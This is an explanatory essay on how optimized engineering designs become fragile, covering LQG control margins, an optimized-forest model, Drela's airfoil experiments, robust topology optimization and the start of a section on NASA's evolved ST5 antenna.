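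Engineers have traditionally protected shells with knockdown factors, which reduce the predicted load by a fixed proportion, or with closely spaced stiffeners. Ning (2015) objects that the resulting shells are too heavy or very expensive, and proposes a method for designing cylinders that are insensitive to imperfections. Designers can also include sensitivity to imperfections in the optimization objective. Pietrzak (1996), in *An alternative approach to optimization of structures prone to instability*, does this either by analyzing how a perfect structure behaves after buckling or by optimizing a structure that already has imperfections. Robust topology optimization also optimizes imperfect structures, with manufacturing errors as the imperfections.

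### A controller with guaranteed margins

A feedback controller measures a machine's condition, compares it with the desired one and adjusts the machine to reduce the difference, many times a second. When a drone tilts, for example, its controller speeds up one motor to level it. Control engineers call the machine the *plant*. Its *state* is the list of numbers that describe its current condition, such as tilt and rate of turn.

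Controllers rely on a model of the system they control, and models are never exact. Engineers use two standard measures of how much error a controller tolerates. The *gain margin* is the range of factors by which the strength of the control action can change before the system becomes unstable. If a motor responds 20% more strongly than the model predicts, the factor is 1.2. The *phase margin* is the extra lag the system tolerates, in degrees of a cycle. At one oscillation per second, a lag of 60 degrees is a delay of one-sixth of a second.

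The *linear-quadratic regulator*, or LQR, is the best controller for a plant with linear equations and a quadratic score. For a control action u and a combination of states z that should stay near zero, the score to minimize is the total over time of

q · z² + u²

where q sets how much deviation matters relative to effort. Neither margin appears in the score. Yet in 1977 Michael Safonov and Michael Athans published a proof that an LQR always tolerates at least 60 degrees of lag, even with several control inputs. It also tolerates any increase in gain and any decrease to just above half. Both margins are therefore guaranteed.

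The proof for a single input is short. Send a sine wave around the loop, and let L be the complex number that gives its change in size and phase after one trip. The system is on the edge of instability if L equals −1 at some frequency, because the wave then sustains itself. Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*, trace the robustness of these controllers to an inequality that Rudolf Kalman derived. For the score above, it follows from the identity

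|1 + L|² = 1 + q · |G|²

where G is the response of z to the control action. The last term can't be negative, so L is always at least a distance of 1 from −1.

The margins follow from this distance. On the real number line, L cannot lie between −2 and 0. Multiplying the gain by m moves L to −1 only if L was −1/m, which is impossible when m is greater than one half because −1/m then lies between −2 and 0. A lag rotates L without changing its size, and any point of size 1 that is at least 1 away from −1 must rotate by at least 60 degrees to reach −1.

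According to MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors*, the guarantee requires positive weights on both states and control effort, and no terms that multiply one by the other. The margins cover errors at the control input, but not every possible error in the plant. Holmberg, in *Comments on "A Revisit to the Gain and Phase Margins"*, discusses an example in which an LQR tolerates only an arbitrarily small change in the plant. The controller must also measure every state exactly, which is rarely possible.

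### The guarantee disappears with an estimator

When sensors are noisy or some states have no sensor, engineers usually add a *Kalman filter*, a program that simulates the plant and corrects the simulation with each new measurement. If the noise is normally distributed with known intensity, the filter gives the best estimate of the state. An LQR that acts on this estimate is called a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, and it has the best average score of any controller that uses those measurements.

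In 1978 John Doyle published a two-state example showing that LQG has no guaranteed margins at all. The plant is

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

The only measurement is x₁ plus noise of intensity 1, and w is a random disturbance of intensity σ. The score is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal control action is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal filter corrects each estimate by d times the error in its prediction of the measurement, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

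Suppose that the real actuator multiplies u by m, while the filter still assumes a factor of 1. With exact measurement of both states, the system is stable for every m above 2/f, with no upper limit. With the filter, stability requires at least

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

If q and σ are both 60, then f and d are both 10. The controller with full measurement then works for any m above 0.2, but the controller with the filter fails if m is above 1.01 or below 0.92. If q and σ are both 10,000, an actuator that is 0.01% too strong destabilizes the system with the filter. Reducing q and σ helps only a little, since m must stay between 0.875 and 1.0625 even as they approach zero.

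Full measurement protects the controller because the controller responds to what the plant actually did. If the actuator is too strong, the effect appears immediately in the measured states. The filter, by contrast, predicts the states partly from the control action, using the wrong value of m, so each action adds an error to the estimate, and the controller then acts on that error. In this example, large values of d and f amplify the cycle.

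Kalman's identity also stops applying at the actuator, because the loop signal now passes through the filter. The LQG score averages over the disturbances w and the measurement noise, always with m = 1, so it doesn't penalize a controller that fails at m = 1.01. The controllers with and without the filter are both exact optima, so a stronger search doesn't explain the difference in robustness.

A counterexample rules out a guarantee but does not show how often LQG controllers are fragile, so engineers have to check each design. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) say only that the controllers are sometimes very sensitive and might work well at a gain of 1 but fail at 0.9 or 1.1.

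Engineers can also recover the margin. *Robustness with observers* (Doyle and Stein, 1979) describes how to adjust the estimator so that the loop approaches the behavior it would have with full measurement. One way to do this in Doyle's example, with q = 1, is to design the estimator as if the disturbance entered only where the control action does, and to exaggerate the disturbance's intensity. Raising the assumed intensity from 1 to a million widens the range of m that the system tolerates from about 0.91–1.08 to about 0.52–6. The estimator is then no longer optimal for the real noise, so the average score gets worse.

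### Tuned to expected disturbances

Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson later argued more generally, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, that systems optimized for an uncertain environment by engineers or natural selection are typically strong against some disturbances and fragile against others. Their evidence is a model of a forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each cell holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands at random, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it through neighboring cells. The score is the average share of cells that still hold trees after the spark.

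Sparks are much more likely in one part of the grid. A program plants trees one at a time, always in the cell that gives the highest expected score. The resulting layout scores above 0.9 and consists of dense patches separated by empty cells that act as firebreaks. Most of the firebreaks are where sparks are common. Where sparks are rare, the program leaves large unbroken patches, because firebreaks take up space that trees could use.

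*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) later solved a continuous version of the model exactly. In two dimensions, the best patch size is proportional to the spark density raised to the power −2/3, so a region where sparks are eight times rarer should have patches four times as large. This is efficient if the estimated spark density is right, but a spark that lands there burns four times as much.

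The optimized forest's performance therefore depends on the assumptions behind it. If sparks start landing evenly across the grid, large patches burn more often than small ones because they are bigger targets. A single tree in a firebreak can also let a fire spread to the next patch. A random forest burns much more on average than the optimized one, but neither change affects it much. Carlson and Doyle note that engineers often protect against such surprises by accepting less than the maximum score.

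They see the same pattern in power grids, computer networks and organisms, but these comparisons are informal. They say the model does not realistically represent any specific system, including a forest. The model shows how optimization can create fragility, but it can't establish that most optimized systems are fragile.

Newman and colleagues' more basic criticism is that the score is an average, which counts one fire that destroys half the forest the same as fifty fires that each destroy 1%. As a result, very large fires are fairly common in the model even if every firebreak is intact and the sparks fall exactly as expected. A forester who especially wanted to avoid ruin would penalize large losses more heavily. When Newman and colleagues did this, total destruction became impossible, and the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with a stronger penalty.

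On this account, much of the danger came from the choice of score, which sacrificed the forest's protection against disaster for less than 2% more timber. Newman and colleagues expect that the cautious forest would also withstand broken firebreaks and unexpected sparks better, because its largest patches are smaller, but they did not test this. They warn that caution could reduce the yield considerably more in other models.

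They also question whether the model fits real fires. Carlson and Doyle had presented it as an explanation for power laws, in which the share of events above a given size falls as a fixed power of that size. The exact solution gives a power of −3/2 for a two-dimensional forest, but data on real forest fires give about −1/2, so very large fires are much more common in reality than in the optimized model.

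## Airfoil optimization: more design freedom, worse performance between test points

The optimized forest performed well under the sparks its planner expected and badly under others. Similarly, a wing flies at many speeds, but an optimizer usually tests only a few. Drela (1998), in *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, kept the score fixed and gave his program more and more freedom to change the shape. His results therefore show how stronger optimization affected performance at speeds the program did not test.

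### Lift, drag and the drag polar

An airfoil is the cross-section of a wing. To compare wings of different sizes at different speeds, engineers use the lift coefficient:

lift coefficient = lift / (½ × air density × speed² × wing area)

The drag coefficient uses the same formula, with drag in place of lift. In level flight, lift has to equal the aircraft's weight, so a slower aircraft needs a higher lift coefficient. An increase from 1.0 to 1.5 corresponds to flying about 18% slower.

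A drag polar is a graph of the drag coefficient against the lift coefficient. A good airfoil has low drag over the whole range of lift the aircraft will use. A score based on drag at a single lift coefficient covers only one point on that graph.

### One test point

Drela started from the DAE-11, an airfoil he had designed by traditional methods in 1987 for *Daedalus*, a human-powered aircraft. It was a demanding baseline because it already improved on earlier airfoils that had flown. The score was drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25.

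With no other requirements, the program soon produced an airfoil that nobody could build. After several attempts, Drela settled on five constraints, which fixed the thickness at each of the two spars (the beams that run along the wing), the angles of the front and back edges, and the pitching moment (the wing's tendency to twist nose-down).

Drela then ran the problem with 5, 10, 20 and 40 free variables. Each variable set the size of one wave-shaped change to the surface, so more variables allowed finer detail. As he added variables, drag at the tested lift fell and then leveled off. He gives the total reduction as 13%, but his printed drag figures, 0.0994 and 0.0836, imply about 16%. Both figures are ten times too large to fit the scale of his graph.

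The rest of the polar got worse. With each increase in variables, the airfoil beat the DAE-11 over a narrower range of lift, and with 40 variables that range was almost gone. The airfoils got worse in practice as their scores improved, much like the overoptimization that researchers later measured with learned reward models.

A small bump that the program added to the wing caused this. At low speeds, the air next to the wing flows smoothly at first, then separates from the surface, becomes turbulent and reattaches. This encloses a pocket of slow air called a separation bubble, and the mixing where the flow reattaches creates drag. The bump filled the bubble, so the air reattached with little mixing.

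But the bubble moves when the lift changes. At lower lift, the air separates from the bump and forms a larger bubble than it would on a smooth wing. At higher lift, the air becomes turbulent well ahead of the bump, which increases friction and soon leads to a stall. With only a few variables, the program could not make a feature as small as the bubble.

Drela stresses that the program correctly solved the problem he gave it. The drag reduction at 1.25 did not come from a simulation error, so a more accurate simulation would not have helped.

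### Two and six test points

Drela next minimized a weighted average of drag at lift coefficients of 1.0 and 1.5, the two ends of the expected range. The resulting airfoil had two bumps, and its drag dipped at the two tested lift coefficients and rose between them. It was still worse in practice than the DAE-11, though by less than before.

With six test points between 0.8 and 1.6, the program made six bumps, and the polar had a shallow dip at each test point. This airfoil was slightly better than the DAE-11 over the lower part of the range, but it had a hollow in its upper surface and a strongly curved trailing edge, both hard to build with the light structures of human-powered aircraft. Exploiting more test points also took more design freedom, since the two-point score leveled off at about 60 variables and the six-point score at about 90.

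### The same pattern near the speed of sound

Drela repeated the experiment with the RAE-2822, an airfoil for faster aircraft, at Mach 0.74, or 74% of the speed of sound. At this speed, some of the air over the wing is supersonic, and it slows abruptly in a shock wave that adds drag. The RAE-2822 was already inefficient in this condition, so it was easier to improve than the DAE-11.

He first fixed the wing's thickness at one place. Drag fell by 40%, but the program had thinned the wing elsewhere, leaving too little room for the wide structural box that a jet needs. He replaced the thickness requirement with a limit on the average strain in that box. The program then cut the drag coefficient from 0.0178 to 0.0112, or 37%, and eliminated the shock.

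Most of this gain occurred near Mach 0.74. At lower Mach numbers the new airfoil had considerably more drag than the original, and above 0.74 a strong shock formed and drag rose quickly. The effect was already known. Padula and Li's *Options for Robust Airfoil Optimization Under Uncertainty* describes a 1977 study by Hicks and Vanderplaats in which minimizing drag at Mach 0.75 increased it at Mach 0.70.

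Optimizing at four test points from Mach 0.68 to 0.76 gave a much better result. Drela considered the new airfoil an attractive improvement on the original, apart from a hollow underside, a thin trailing edge and a stronger nose-down moment. It still had a bump for each test point, but the bumps were far milder than those on the DAE-11.

### What the program traded away

In the one-point runs, the bump that lowered drag at the tested condition raised it at others. Pitching moment survived in the DAE-11 runs only because Drela constrained it. Before he did, the program pushed it strongly nose-down, which would have required a heavier wing. He left it unconstrained in the RAE-2822 runs, and it got worse.

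The six-point airfoil had small irregularities over most of its surface. These were a case of drift, because tiny changes in curvature had almost no effect on drag. An engineer can smooth out the irregularities afterwards with almost no loss in performance, whereas removing the bumps would also remove the drag reduction they provide.

Drela also offers a simpler explanation for poor off-design performance, which is that bad airfoils vastly outnumber good ones. If so, a quality that changes during optimization will usually end up bad even if the optimizer isn't pushing it in either direction.

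### How many test points are enough?

Drela suggested that the number of test points has to grow in proportion to the number of free variables. Li, Huyse and Padula (2001) proved a specific version of this in *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range*. A designer who minimizes a weighted average of drag using m free variables needs at least m + 1 test points to avoid tuning the airfoil to them.

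The proof uses the gradient of drag at each Mach number, which lists how fast that drag changes as each variable changes. At the optimum, the weighted gradients for the r test points add up to zero, so they span at most r − 1 dimensions. If r is no larger than m, some change of shape leaves drag at every test point the same, to a first approximation. That change will generally affect drag at some other Mach number, so a small step one way or the other will lower it.

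A step of size t reduces the untested drag in proportion to t and increases the tested drag only in proportion to t². For t = 0.01, the changes are 0.01 and 0.0001, each multiplied by a constant that depends on the problem. The optimizer does not take this step because the untested drag is not in the score. With 20 variables and four test points, the tested drag is flat to first order in at least 17 independent directions.

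The theorem does not quantify how badly the airfoil will perform between test points, and it does not guarantee good performance with m + 1 test points. Following the rule also takes a lot of computation, because every test point needs its own simulation.

### Cheaper remedies

Li and colleagues proposed a *profile method* that works with fewer test points. At each step, it looks for the smallest change in shape that reduces drag by about the same percentage at every test point.

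They compared it with two alternatives, using 20 variables and four test points between Mach 0.7 and 0.8. One kept the test points fixed and minimized a weighted average. The other, based on work by Luc Huyse and Michael Lewis, moved the test points randomly at each step, so the program could not tune the shape to fixed points. The table shows the drag reductions, checked at 24 Mach numbers.

| Method | Smallest reduction | Average reduction | Dips at test points |
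|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test points | 46.2% | 81.1% | yes |
| Random test points | 49.6% | 82.6% | no |
| Profile method | 1.4% | 69.7% | no |

The profile method produced a smooth curve, but its airfoil had more drag across the range than either alternative. An airfoil with a scalloped curve can therefore have less drag overall than one with a smooth curve. Moving the test points avoided the dips and gave the best result on both measures.

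The fixed-point airfoil did much better off-design than Drela's one-point DAE-11, but the comparison is hardly fair. The optimization started from a plain symmetric airfoil that Padula and Li call a poor choice for these speeds, so it was easy to improve at every Mach number. The simulation also ignored viscosity, so there were no separation bubbles to fill. Off-design drag largely fell as the score improved. Even the dips appeared only after step 25 of about 32.

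Padula and Li later found that a four-point run could produce nearly the same drag curve as a 21-point run, with about a fifth of the simulation work. For the four-point run, they switched off the requirement to reduce drag at every test point. They kept a preference for small changes of shape and a limit on the size of each step, and these may explain much of the method's success.

Optimizing over a few test points also helped with a complete wing. *Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Investigations of the Common Research Model Wing Benchmark* (Lyu, Kenway and Martins, 2015) used 720 shape variables on a wing similar in size to a Boeing 777's. Optimizing for one cruise condition reduced drag by 8.5%, but it gave the outer wing a sharp leading edge, from which air tends to separate at other angles. Averaging over five conditions made the edge less sharp and significantly improved off-design performance,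 but raised drag at the original cruise condition by about 1%.

Five test points are far fewer than the 721 the theorem requires, so the wing could still have been better at other conditions. Lyu and colleagues say that improving the leading edge further would require adding a low-speed condition.

Reducing the number of design variables from 720 to 192 raised drag at cruise by only about 0.3%, and reducing it to 18 raised drag by nearly 3%. Most of the extra variables therefore improved the score very little. The comparison covered only the cruise condition, so it is unclear whether the simpler wings were also more robust.

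### Revising the problem instead of the shape

Drela concluded that airfoil optimization was "still an iterative cut-and-try undertaking", except that designers now revise the problem statement instead of the shape. They often can't tell which requirements are missing until they see what the program does without them.

*NeuralFoil* (Sharpe and Hansman, 2025) supports this. Sharpe and Hansman returned to the six-point *Daedalus* problem with 18 shape variables. They replaced the usual flow simulation with a neural network trained on results from XFoil, a standard airfoil program. The optimization took about seven seconds on a laptop and produced an airfoil close to the DAE-11 in both shape and drag. The 18 variables presumably left less room for narrow bumps than Drela's 90.

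One difference was a slight hollow in the lower surface. *Daedalus* had a thin plastic covering shrunk over its ribs, and the covering would have lifted off at a hollow. Drela knew this when he drew the DAE-11 by hand, but the optimization problem did not include the requirement, and still did not 27 years after he wrote about it.

When a neural network computes the score, the optimizer can also exploit the network's errors. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) maximized the ratio of lift to drag at a single condition. Without constraints, the search went to meaningless shapes with predicted ratios of 400 to 700, where the network's confidence measure was close to zero. With constraints, including a minimum confidence, the network predicted a ratio of about 360, and XFoil computed about 327. On the six-point *Daedalus* problem, the network and XFoil agreed to within 0.5% for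 the four best designs. The extra test points may not explain the closer agreement, because the two tasks also differ in other ways.

Adding a constraint doesn't always solve the problem. When Fazliani and colleagues minimized drag for an aircraft whose body and wings form a single surface, the program produced an implausibly short, stubby shape. After they ruled out such shapes, the program produced a different extreme design whose predicted drag was still unrealistically low.

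Many research benchmarks still use only one test condition, including all three test cases in *Derivative-free optimization is competitive for aerodynamic design optimization in moderate dimensions* (Plaban, Bachman and Renganathan, 2025). In *Robust Airfoil Design Optimization via a Bilevel Model-Based Methodology*, by contrast, Kurt, Bük and colleagues (2026) score each version of the RAE-2822 by its worst lift-to-drag ratio over a range of speeds and angles. They leave pitching moment out of the optimization and monitor it separately to make sure it stays acceptable.

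## Topology optimization: computed structures and manufacturing error

Drela's airfoil programs adjusted at most about 90 numbers. *Topology optimization*, the method behind the one-kilogram bracket, adjusts one number for every cell of a grid that may have millions of cells. Those numbers determine where the bars and holes go and how thick the bars are. With so much freedom, a program can exploit errors in the simulation and can produce shapes that work only if the factory makes them exactly.

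### How the program distributes material

The program gives each cell a density ρ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). A factory can't make half-solid metal, but intermediate densities let the program change the design gradually. To discourage them in the final design, most programs use a rule called SIMP (Solid Isotropic Material with Penalization). In the version that Alexandersen and Lazarov (2014), in *Robust topology optimisation of microstructural details without length scale separation*, use, the stiffness of the material in a cell is

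E(ρ) = E_min + ρᵖ (E_max − E_min)

E_max is the stiffness of solid metal, and E_min is a tiny value that keeps the equations solvable where cells are empty. The exponent p is usually 3, so a half-dense cell has half the material of a solid one but only about an eighth of its stiffness. Two half-dense cells sharing a load side by side are together a quarter as stiff as one solid cell, so moving all the material into one of them makes the pair four times as stiff at the same weight.

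The program starts with a simple layout, such as the same density everywhere. It then solves the equation K u = f, where f lists the forces, u lists how far the corners of the cells move, and K is a matrix built from the stiffness of every cell. Compliance is f · u. Next, the program calculates how much compliance would change if it made cell e slightly denser:

change per unit of density = −p ρₑᵖ⁻¹ (E_max − E_min) × (uₑᵀ K₀ uₑ)

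The last factor measures how much the cell is deforming, where K₀ is the stiffness matrix of a standard cell. The result is never positive, because extra material can't make the part less stiff. But the total volume is limited, so the program moves material from cells that barely deform to cells that deform a lot. It then solves the equations again and repeats, often for several hundred rounds.

### Checkerboards

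In its plain form, topology optimization often fills whole regions with a checkerboard of solid and empty cells, in which the solid cells touch only at their corners. In the simulation, force passes through the point where two corners meet. Real metal would have no width there, so the part would fall apart. Lazarov, Wang and Sigmund (2016), in *Length scale and manufacturability in density-based topology optimization*, attribute checkerboards to the way the simulation divides the part into cells and say that they are not optimal solutions.

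The program gave up solid connections for a gain that exists only in the simulation. Removing a checkerboard may therefore worsen the computed score without making the real part less stiff. The airfoil searches that reached meaningless lift-to-drag ratios exploited errors in a neural network, and checkerboards show that a physics simulation can have exploitable errors too.

The usual remedy is a *density filter*, which replaces each cell's density with a weighted average of the densities within some radius, giving nearer cells more weight. The filter turns a checkerboard into densities of about one half, which are inefficient under SIMP.

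### Ever finer members

On a finer grid, the program may produce a different layout with more, thinner members, rather than the same design with smoother edges. The problem is ill-posed, which here means that no best design exists, because a finer layout can always improve on the last one.

A coarse grid keeps bars thick because no bar can be thinner than one cell. On a finer grid, the program can make thinner bars to gain stiffness. This gain is real, unlike the gain from a checkerboard, but it can be small. In *Manufacturing tolerant topology optimization* (2009), Ole Sigmund, an engineer at the Technical University of Denmark, tried three filter radii for a beam on the same 240-by-80 grid. Cutting the radius to a quarter allowed much finer details but reduced compliance by only 3%. The comparison is rough because he optimized a slightly thinned version of each beam rather than the beam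 itself.

A filter also blurs the edges of the design. When Lazarov's team optimized an L-shaped bracket with a filter alone, the result had wide gray borders and a compliance of 201.5. They then added a *projection*, which pushes filtered densities above a threshold toward 1 and those below it toward 0. Compliance fell to 149.5, and almost all the gray disappeared. But projection can bring back tiny details that the filter had blurred. Wang, Lazarov and Sigmund show in *On projection methods, convergence and robust formulations in topology optimization* (2011) that simple projections do not ensure that local details converge as the grid gets finer.

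### Hinges that are too thin

A compliant mechanism is a single piece of material that moves by bending, such as a one-piece gripper. Sigmund's main example is a force inverter, in which a push at the input end moves the output end in the opposite direction. The score is how far the output end moves.

The plain method produced stiff bars joined by tiny hinges, some of them just two cells meeting at a corner. Nearly all the bending happened at the hinges, which concentrates stress there and makes a break likely. If the factory removes slightly too much material, the mechanism falls to pieces, and if it removes too little, the hinges are too thick to bend. Optimizing for larger movement had reduced both strength and tolerance of manufacturing error.

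Some of that movement may also be an artifact of the simulation, which makes corner hinges stiffer than real ones. Of three inverters Sigmund designed with different filters, the one with the sharpest corner hinges had the best score, 2.55, compared with 2.25 and 2.13 for those with blurrier hinges. He also chose soft input and output springs so that such hinges would appear. A stiffer output spring gives thicker hinges and less movement. His inverters therefore show that the problem can occur, but not how often. In practice, engineers usually redrew the hinges by hand.

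### Loads that nobody specified

As in the one-kilogram bracket, metal that would resist an unspecified load has to compete with metal that resists the specified one.

Suppose a weight hangs from a ceiling. The stiffest design for a given amount of metal is a single vertical bar, which hardly resists a sideways push if its upper end can pivot. Using the same metal for two pivoting bars that meet at the weight, each leaning 10 degrees from vertical, would reduce vertical stiffness by 6% but raise sideways stiffness from almost nothing to 3% of the single bar's vertical stiffness. A program that scores designs only under the vertical load will choose the single bar and lose this sideways stiffness.

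Engineers can add a sideways push as a second load, but this works only for loads they think of. The structure may also resist a load in nearly the same direction as the specified one, since the same bars support both.

### Optimizing the worst of three versions

Sigmund describes a manufacturing error in a light splitter, a thin plate with a pattern of small holes that researchers had designed using topology optimization. They made one for a professor's retirement celebration, but the electron beam was out of focus, so every hole came out too large and many fine details merged. The device was so clearly useless that nobody tested it.

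His remedy was to score three versions of each design: the intended one, an *eroded* one with a thin layer removed from every surface, and a *dilated* one with a layer added. The program then solves

minimize max( f(eroded), f(intended), f(dilated) )

where f is the number to be lowered, such as compliance. There is still only one set of densities to adjust, because the program computes the eroded and dilated versions from it. In *Topology Optimization for Large-Scale Additive Manufacturing*, Fernández, Ayas and colleagues (2021) compare the error to a milling tool that runs slightly to one side of its path.

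On the inverter, the program exploited a flaw in this formulation too. The eroded and dilated versions both scored 2.00, while the intended version scored 2.19. Because the intended version did not have the worst score, the program could add stray material to it without penalty. It left gray patches that vanished in the eroded version but became solid in the dilated one, where they improved its performance. The dilated version filled 52% of the space, although the intended version was limited to 30%.

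Sigmund then scored only the eroded and intended versions. The corner hinges disappeared, and both versions performed equally well. But the dilated version, which he no longer scored, did badly. With the largest tolerance, its output moved less than half as far as the other two versions' outputs. The inverter tolerated only the errors it had been optimized for, much as Drela's airfoils did well only near their test points. Sigmund's solution was to manufacture a shape halfway between the two scored versions, so that moderate errors in either direction would stay within the tested range.

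Wang, Lazarov and Sigmund kept all three versions and made them by applying three thresholds to the same filtered densities. A high threshold gives the eroded version and a low one gives the dilated version. Lazarov and colleagues point out that this closely resembles electron-beam manufacturing. The beam spreads as it enters a coating, and this spreading acts like the filter. A chemical then removes the coating wherever the exposure exceeds a threshold that depends on the chemical's temperature and strength.

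For other processes, the error is only approximately a layer of even thickness. According to Lazarov and colleagues, allowing for uneven errors has little effect on the best layout for most mechanical parts, but it can greatly change the layout of devices that guide waves.

If the score is compliance, the eroded version is always the worst, because it has the least material. The program then has to simulate only that version, so robustness adds almost no computing time.

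### A minimum thickness that nobody requested

The robust score has no term for bar thickness or gap width, yet designs optimized for it usually have a clear minimum for both. *Note on the minimum length scale and its defining parameters* (Trillet, Duysinx and Fernández, 2021) derives these minimums from the filter radius and the thresholds.

Suppose the filter radius is six cells and the thresholds are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. After filtering, a long solid strip six cells wide has a density of 0.75 along its center line and 0.5 at its edges. The intended version of the strip, which uses the 0.5 threshold, is therefore six cells wide, and the eroded version, which uses 0.75, just disappears. Any narrower strip would also be missing from the eroded version and so wouldn't improve the worst case, which is why the program uses that material elsewhere.

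A gap narrower than six cells closes in the dilated version. In a stiffness problem, this uses material without stiffening the eroded version, but that matters only if the volume limit applies to the dilated version. Trillet and colleagues found that the problem must include all three versions to control both bars and gaps.

Optimizing for robustness therefore also favors a minimum thickness, because a very thin bar contributes nothing once it has eroded away. But Lazarov and colleagues warn that this minimum is guaranteed only if all three versions have the same arrangement of bars and holes, and they cite exceptions in optics, acoustics and compliant mechanisms. Engineers now often choose the filter radius to get the thickness they want, and in those cases thickness is no longer an unmeasured quality.

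### A stress limit met at only one thickness

In *Large scale three-dimensional manufacturing tolerant stress-constrained topology optimization*, da Silva, Aage and colleagues (2020) minimized the volume of an L-shaped part on a grid of 16.4 million cells. They required stress to stay within the yield strength everywhere, apart from a 5% numerical allowance.

The plain optimum filled 10.3% of the grid. Da Silva and colleagues changed the threshold in small steps to make the part slightly thinner or thicker, and recalculated the peak stress each time. Only the intended shape met the stress limit. Both thinning and thickening pushed the peak stress far above it.

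Minimizing volume removes any metal that isn't needed to meet the limit, so the part has little margin if a bar comes out thin. The columns whose buckling loads coincided were fragile for a similar reason. The reason a thicker part can fail is less obvious, but extra metal can change the shape of corners and how the bars share the load.

Two robust versions stayed within 3% of the limit across the whole range of thicknesses they were designed for. However, in another test, a part scored at three thicknesses met the limit at all three but exceeded it by 34.5% in between. Some small holes were present in the eroded and intended versions but not in the dilated one, so the three versions differed in more than wall thickness. Scoring five thicknesses reduced the excess to 6.8%. Filtering and projecting the design twice reduced it to 5% with only three thicknesses, though the part needed 21% more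 material.

According to da Silva and colleagues, the number of thicknesses needed is not known in advance. In one finely detailed design, increasing the number from three to five reduced the excess from 21% to 4% with almost no change in volume.

Robustness to manufacturing error also did not make a part strong. Da Silva's team used the robust method to optimize a cracked block twice with the same amount of material, once to minimize compliance and once under the stress limit. The block optimized for compliance had 28% lower compliance than the other but twice the peak stress, because nothing in its score rewarded rounding the corner at the crack.

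### What robustness costs

The table compares plain and robust designs. The L-bracket and gripper come from Lazarov and colleagues, the inverter from Sigmund, and the stress-limited part from da Silva and colleagues.

| Part | Measure | Plain | Robust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-bracket | compliance | 149.5 | 151.0 | 1% higher |
| Gripper | output movement | 1.02 | 0.91 | 11% less |
| Inverter, small tolerance | output movement | 2.25 | 2.19 | 3% less |
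| Inverter, large tolerance | output movement | 2.25 | 1.69 | 25% less |
| Stress-limited part, smaller tolerance | share of grid filled | 10.3% | 13.1% | 28% more material |
| Stress-limited part, larger tolerance | share of grid filled | 10.3% | 15.1% | 47% more material |

The 1% difference for the bracket is too small to distinguish from noise, since a slightly different robust run gave a compliance of 148.3, which is better than the plain design's. At least at this tolerance, there was little trade-off between robustness and stiffness.

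Robustness clearly reduces performance more for the mechanisms, but the figures probably overstate the loss. The plain inverter's score relies on hinges that the simulation models incorrectly. The robust inverter's figures are for the two scored versions, and the halfway shape that Sigmund would actually manufacture may do better. He checked this for his own gripper, whose halfway shape scored 0.94, compared with 0.97 for the plain design.

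The stress-limited part needed the most extra material to become robust. Some of that material may be due to the double filtering, which da Silva and colleagues used only for the robust versions. Even so, a designer who saw only the 10.3% figure would greatly underestimate how much metal a dependable part needs.

### Small errors and larger ones

Engineers can also check a finished design by calculating how small changes would affect it. Aliahmadi, Sheedy and van Anders (2025), in *Filters reveal emergent structure in computational morphogenesis*, argue that such checks can miss weaknesses that appear only with larger changes. Their "filters" are unrelated to the density filters described above. They sample many designs, most of them worse than the optimum, and give a design with compliance C a weight of

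e^(−C/T)

This is the Boltzmann optimizer's weighting with T = 1/k, so lowering T concentrates the sample on designs close to the best one.

For a flat cantilever, Aliahmadi and colleagues lowered T gradually and recorded when each cell became fixed as solid or empty. Cells next to the supports and the load became fixed first, while the average compliance was still at least three times the minimum. A frame connecting them formed as the average fell from about three times the minimum to two. The bars inside the frame became fixed last. The researchers infer that manufacturing errors do more harm in cells that become fixed early than in those that become fixed late. If so, an engineer could use a map of these cells to decide where to pay for precise manufacturing.

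The argument is plausible, but the study demonstrates the maps only on simulated cantilevers scored by compliance, and it gives no example of a part that passed a small-change check and then failed. Lazarov and colleagues offer some support from earlier work, in which methods that estimated the effect of errors from a single point could tune the design to that point. Da Silva's part with the 34.5% excess is more direct evidence that a few successful checks can miss a serious weakness, although those checks were at widely spaced thicknesses.

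### From a computed shape to a real part

A design can tolerate small errors and still be hard to make. Fernández and colleagues say that the complexity of optimized shapes is a problem for even the most advanced 3D printers. Large printers, which lay down thick beads of metal, plastic or concrete, also deposit too much material at sharp corners and wherever the nozzle crosses its own path, and can deposit too much or too little at T-shaped joints. Engineers can adjust the design for the printer afterwards, but it will then probably no longer be optimal.

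Fernández and colleagues propose two ways to include the nozzle in the optimization. One requires every bar to be exactly as wide as the nozzle, which is simple but can considerably reduce performance. The other optimizes a thin skeleton that can also serve as the nozzle's path, and scores the thickened part, which reduces performance less. Both methods address only the geometry of the nozzle's path, not other printing problems such as steep overhangs and distortion from heat.

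Lazarov and colleagues report that robust designs for auxetic materials, which get wider when stretched, went from computation to manufacture without manual redrawing. This is encouraging because engineers used to redraw the hinges of compliant mechanisms by hand, but one successful project can't establish how reliable the method is.

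## Evolved antennas and circuits: hardware that was built and tested

Few of the optimized airfoils and structures in the last two sections were built, so most evidence of their weaknesses comes from simulation. Engineers built and measured the antennas and circuits below. All came from *evolutionary algorithms*, which keep a population of candidate designs. In each generation, the program scores every design, favors the better ones as parents, and makes new designs by combining parents and adding random changes called mutations.

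The first evolved hardware in space was an antenna for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a NASA mission that launched three small satellites in 2006. The project that produced it had included tolerance of manufacturing errors in one of its scores, so the antenna's success is poor evidence that such tolerance survives when nobody measures it.

### What the antenna had to do

*Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) lists the original requirements. The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams, fit in a cylinder about 15 cm wide and 15 cm high, transmit at 8,470 MHz and receive at about 7,209 MHz.

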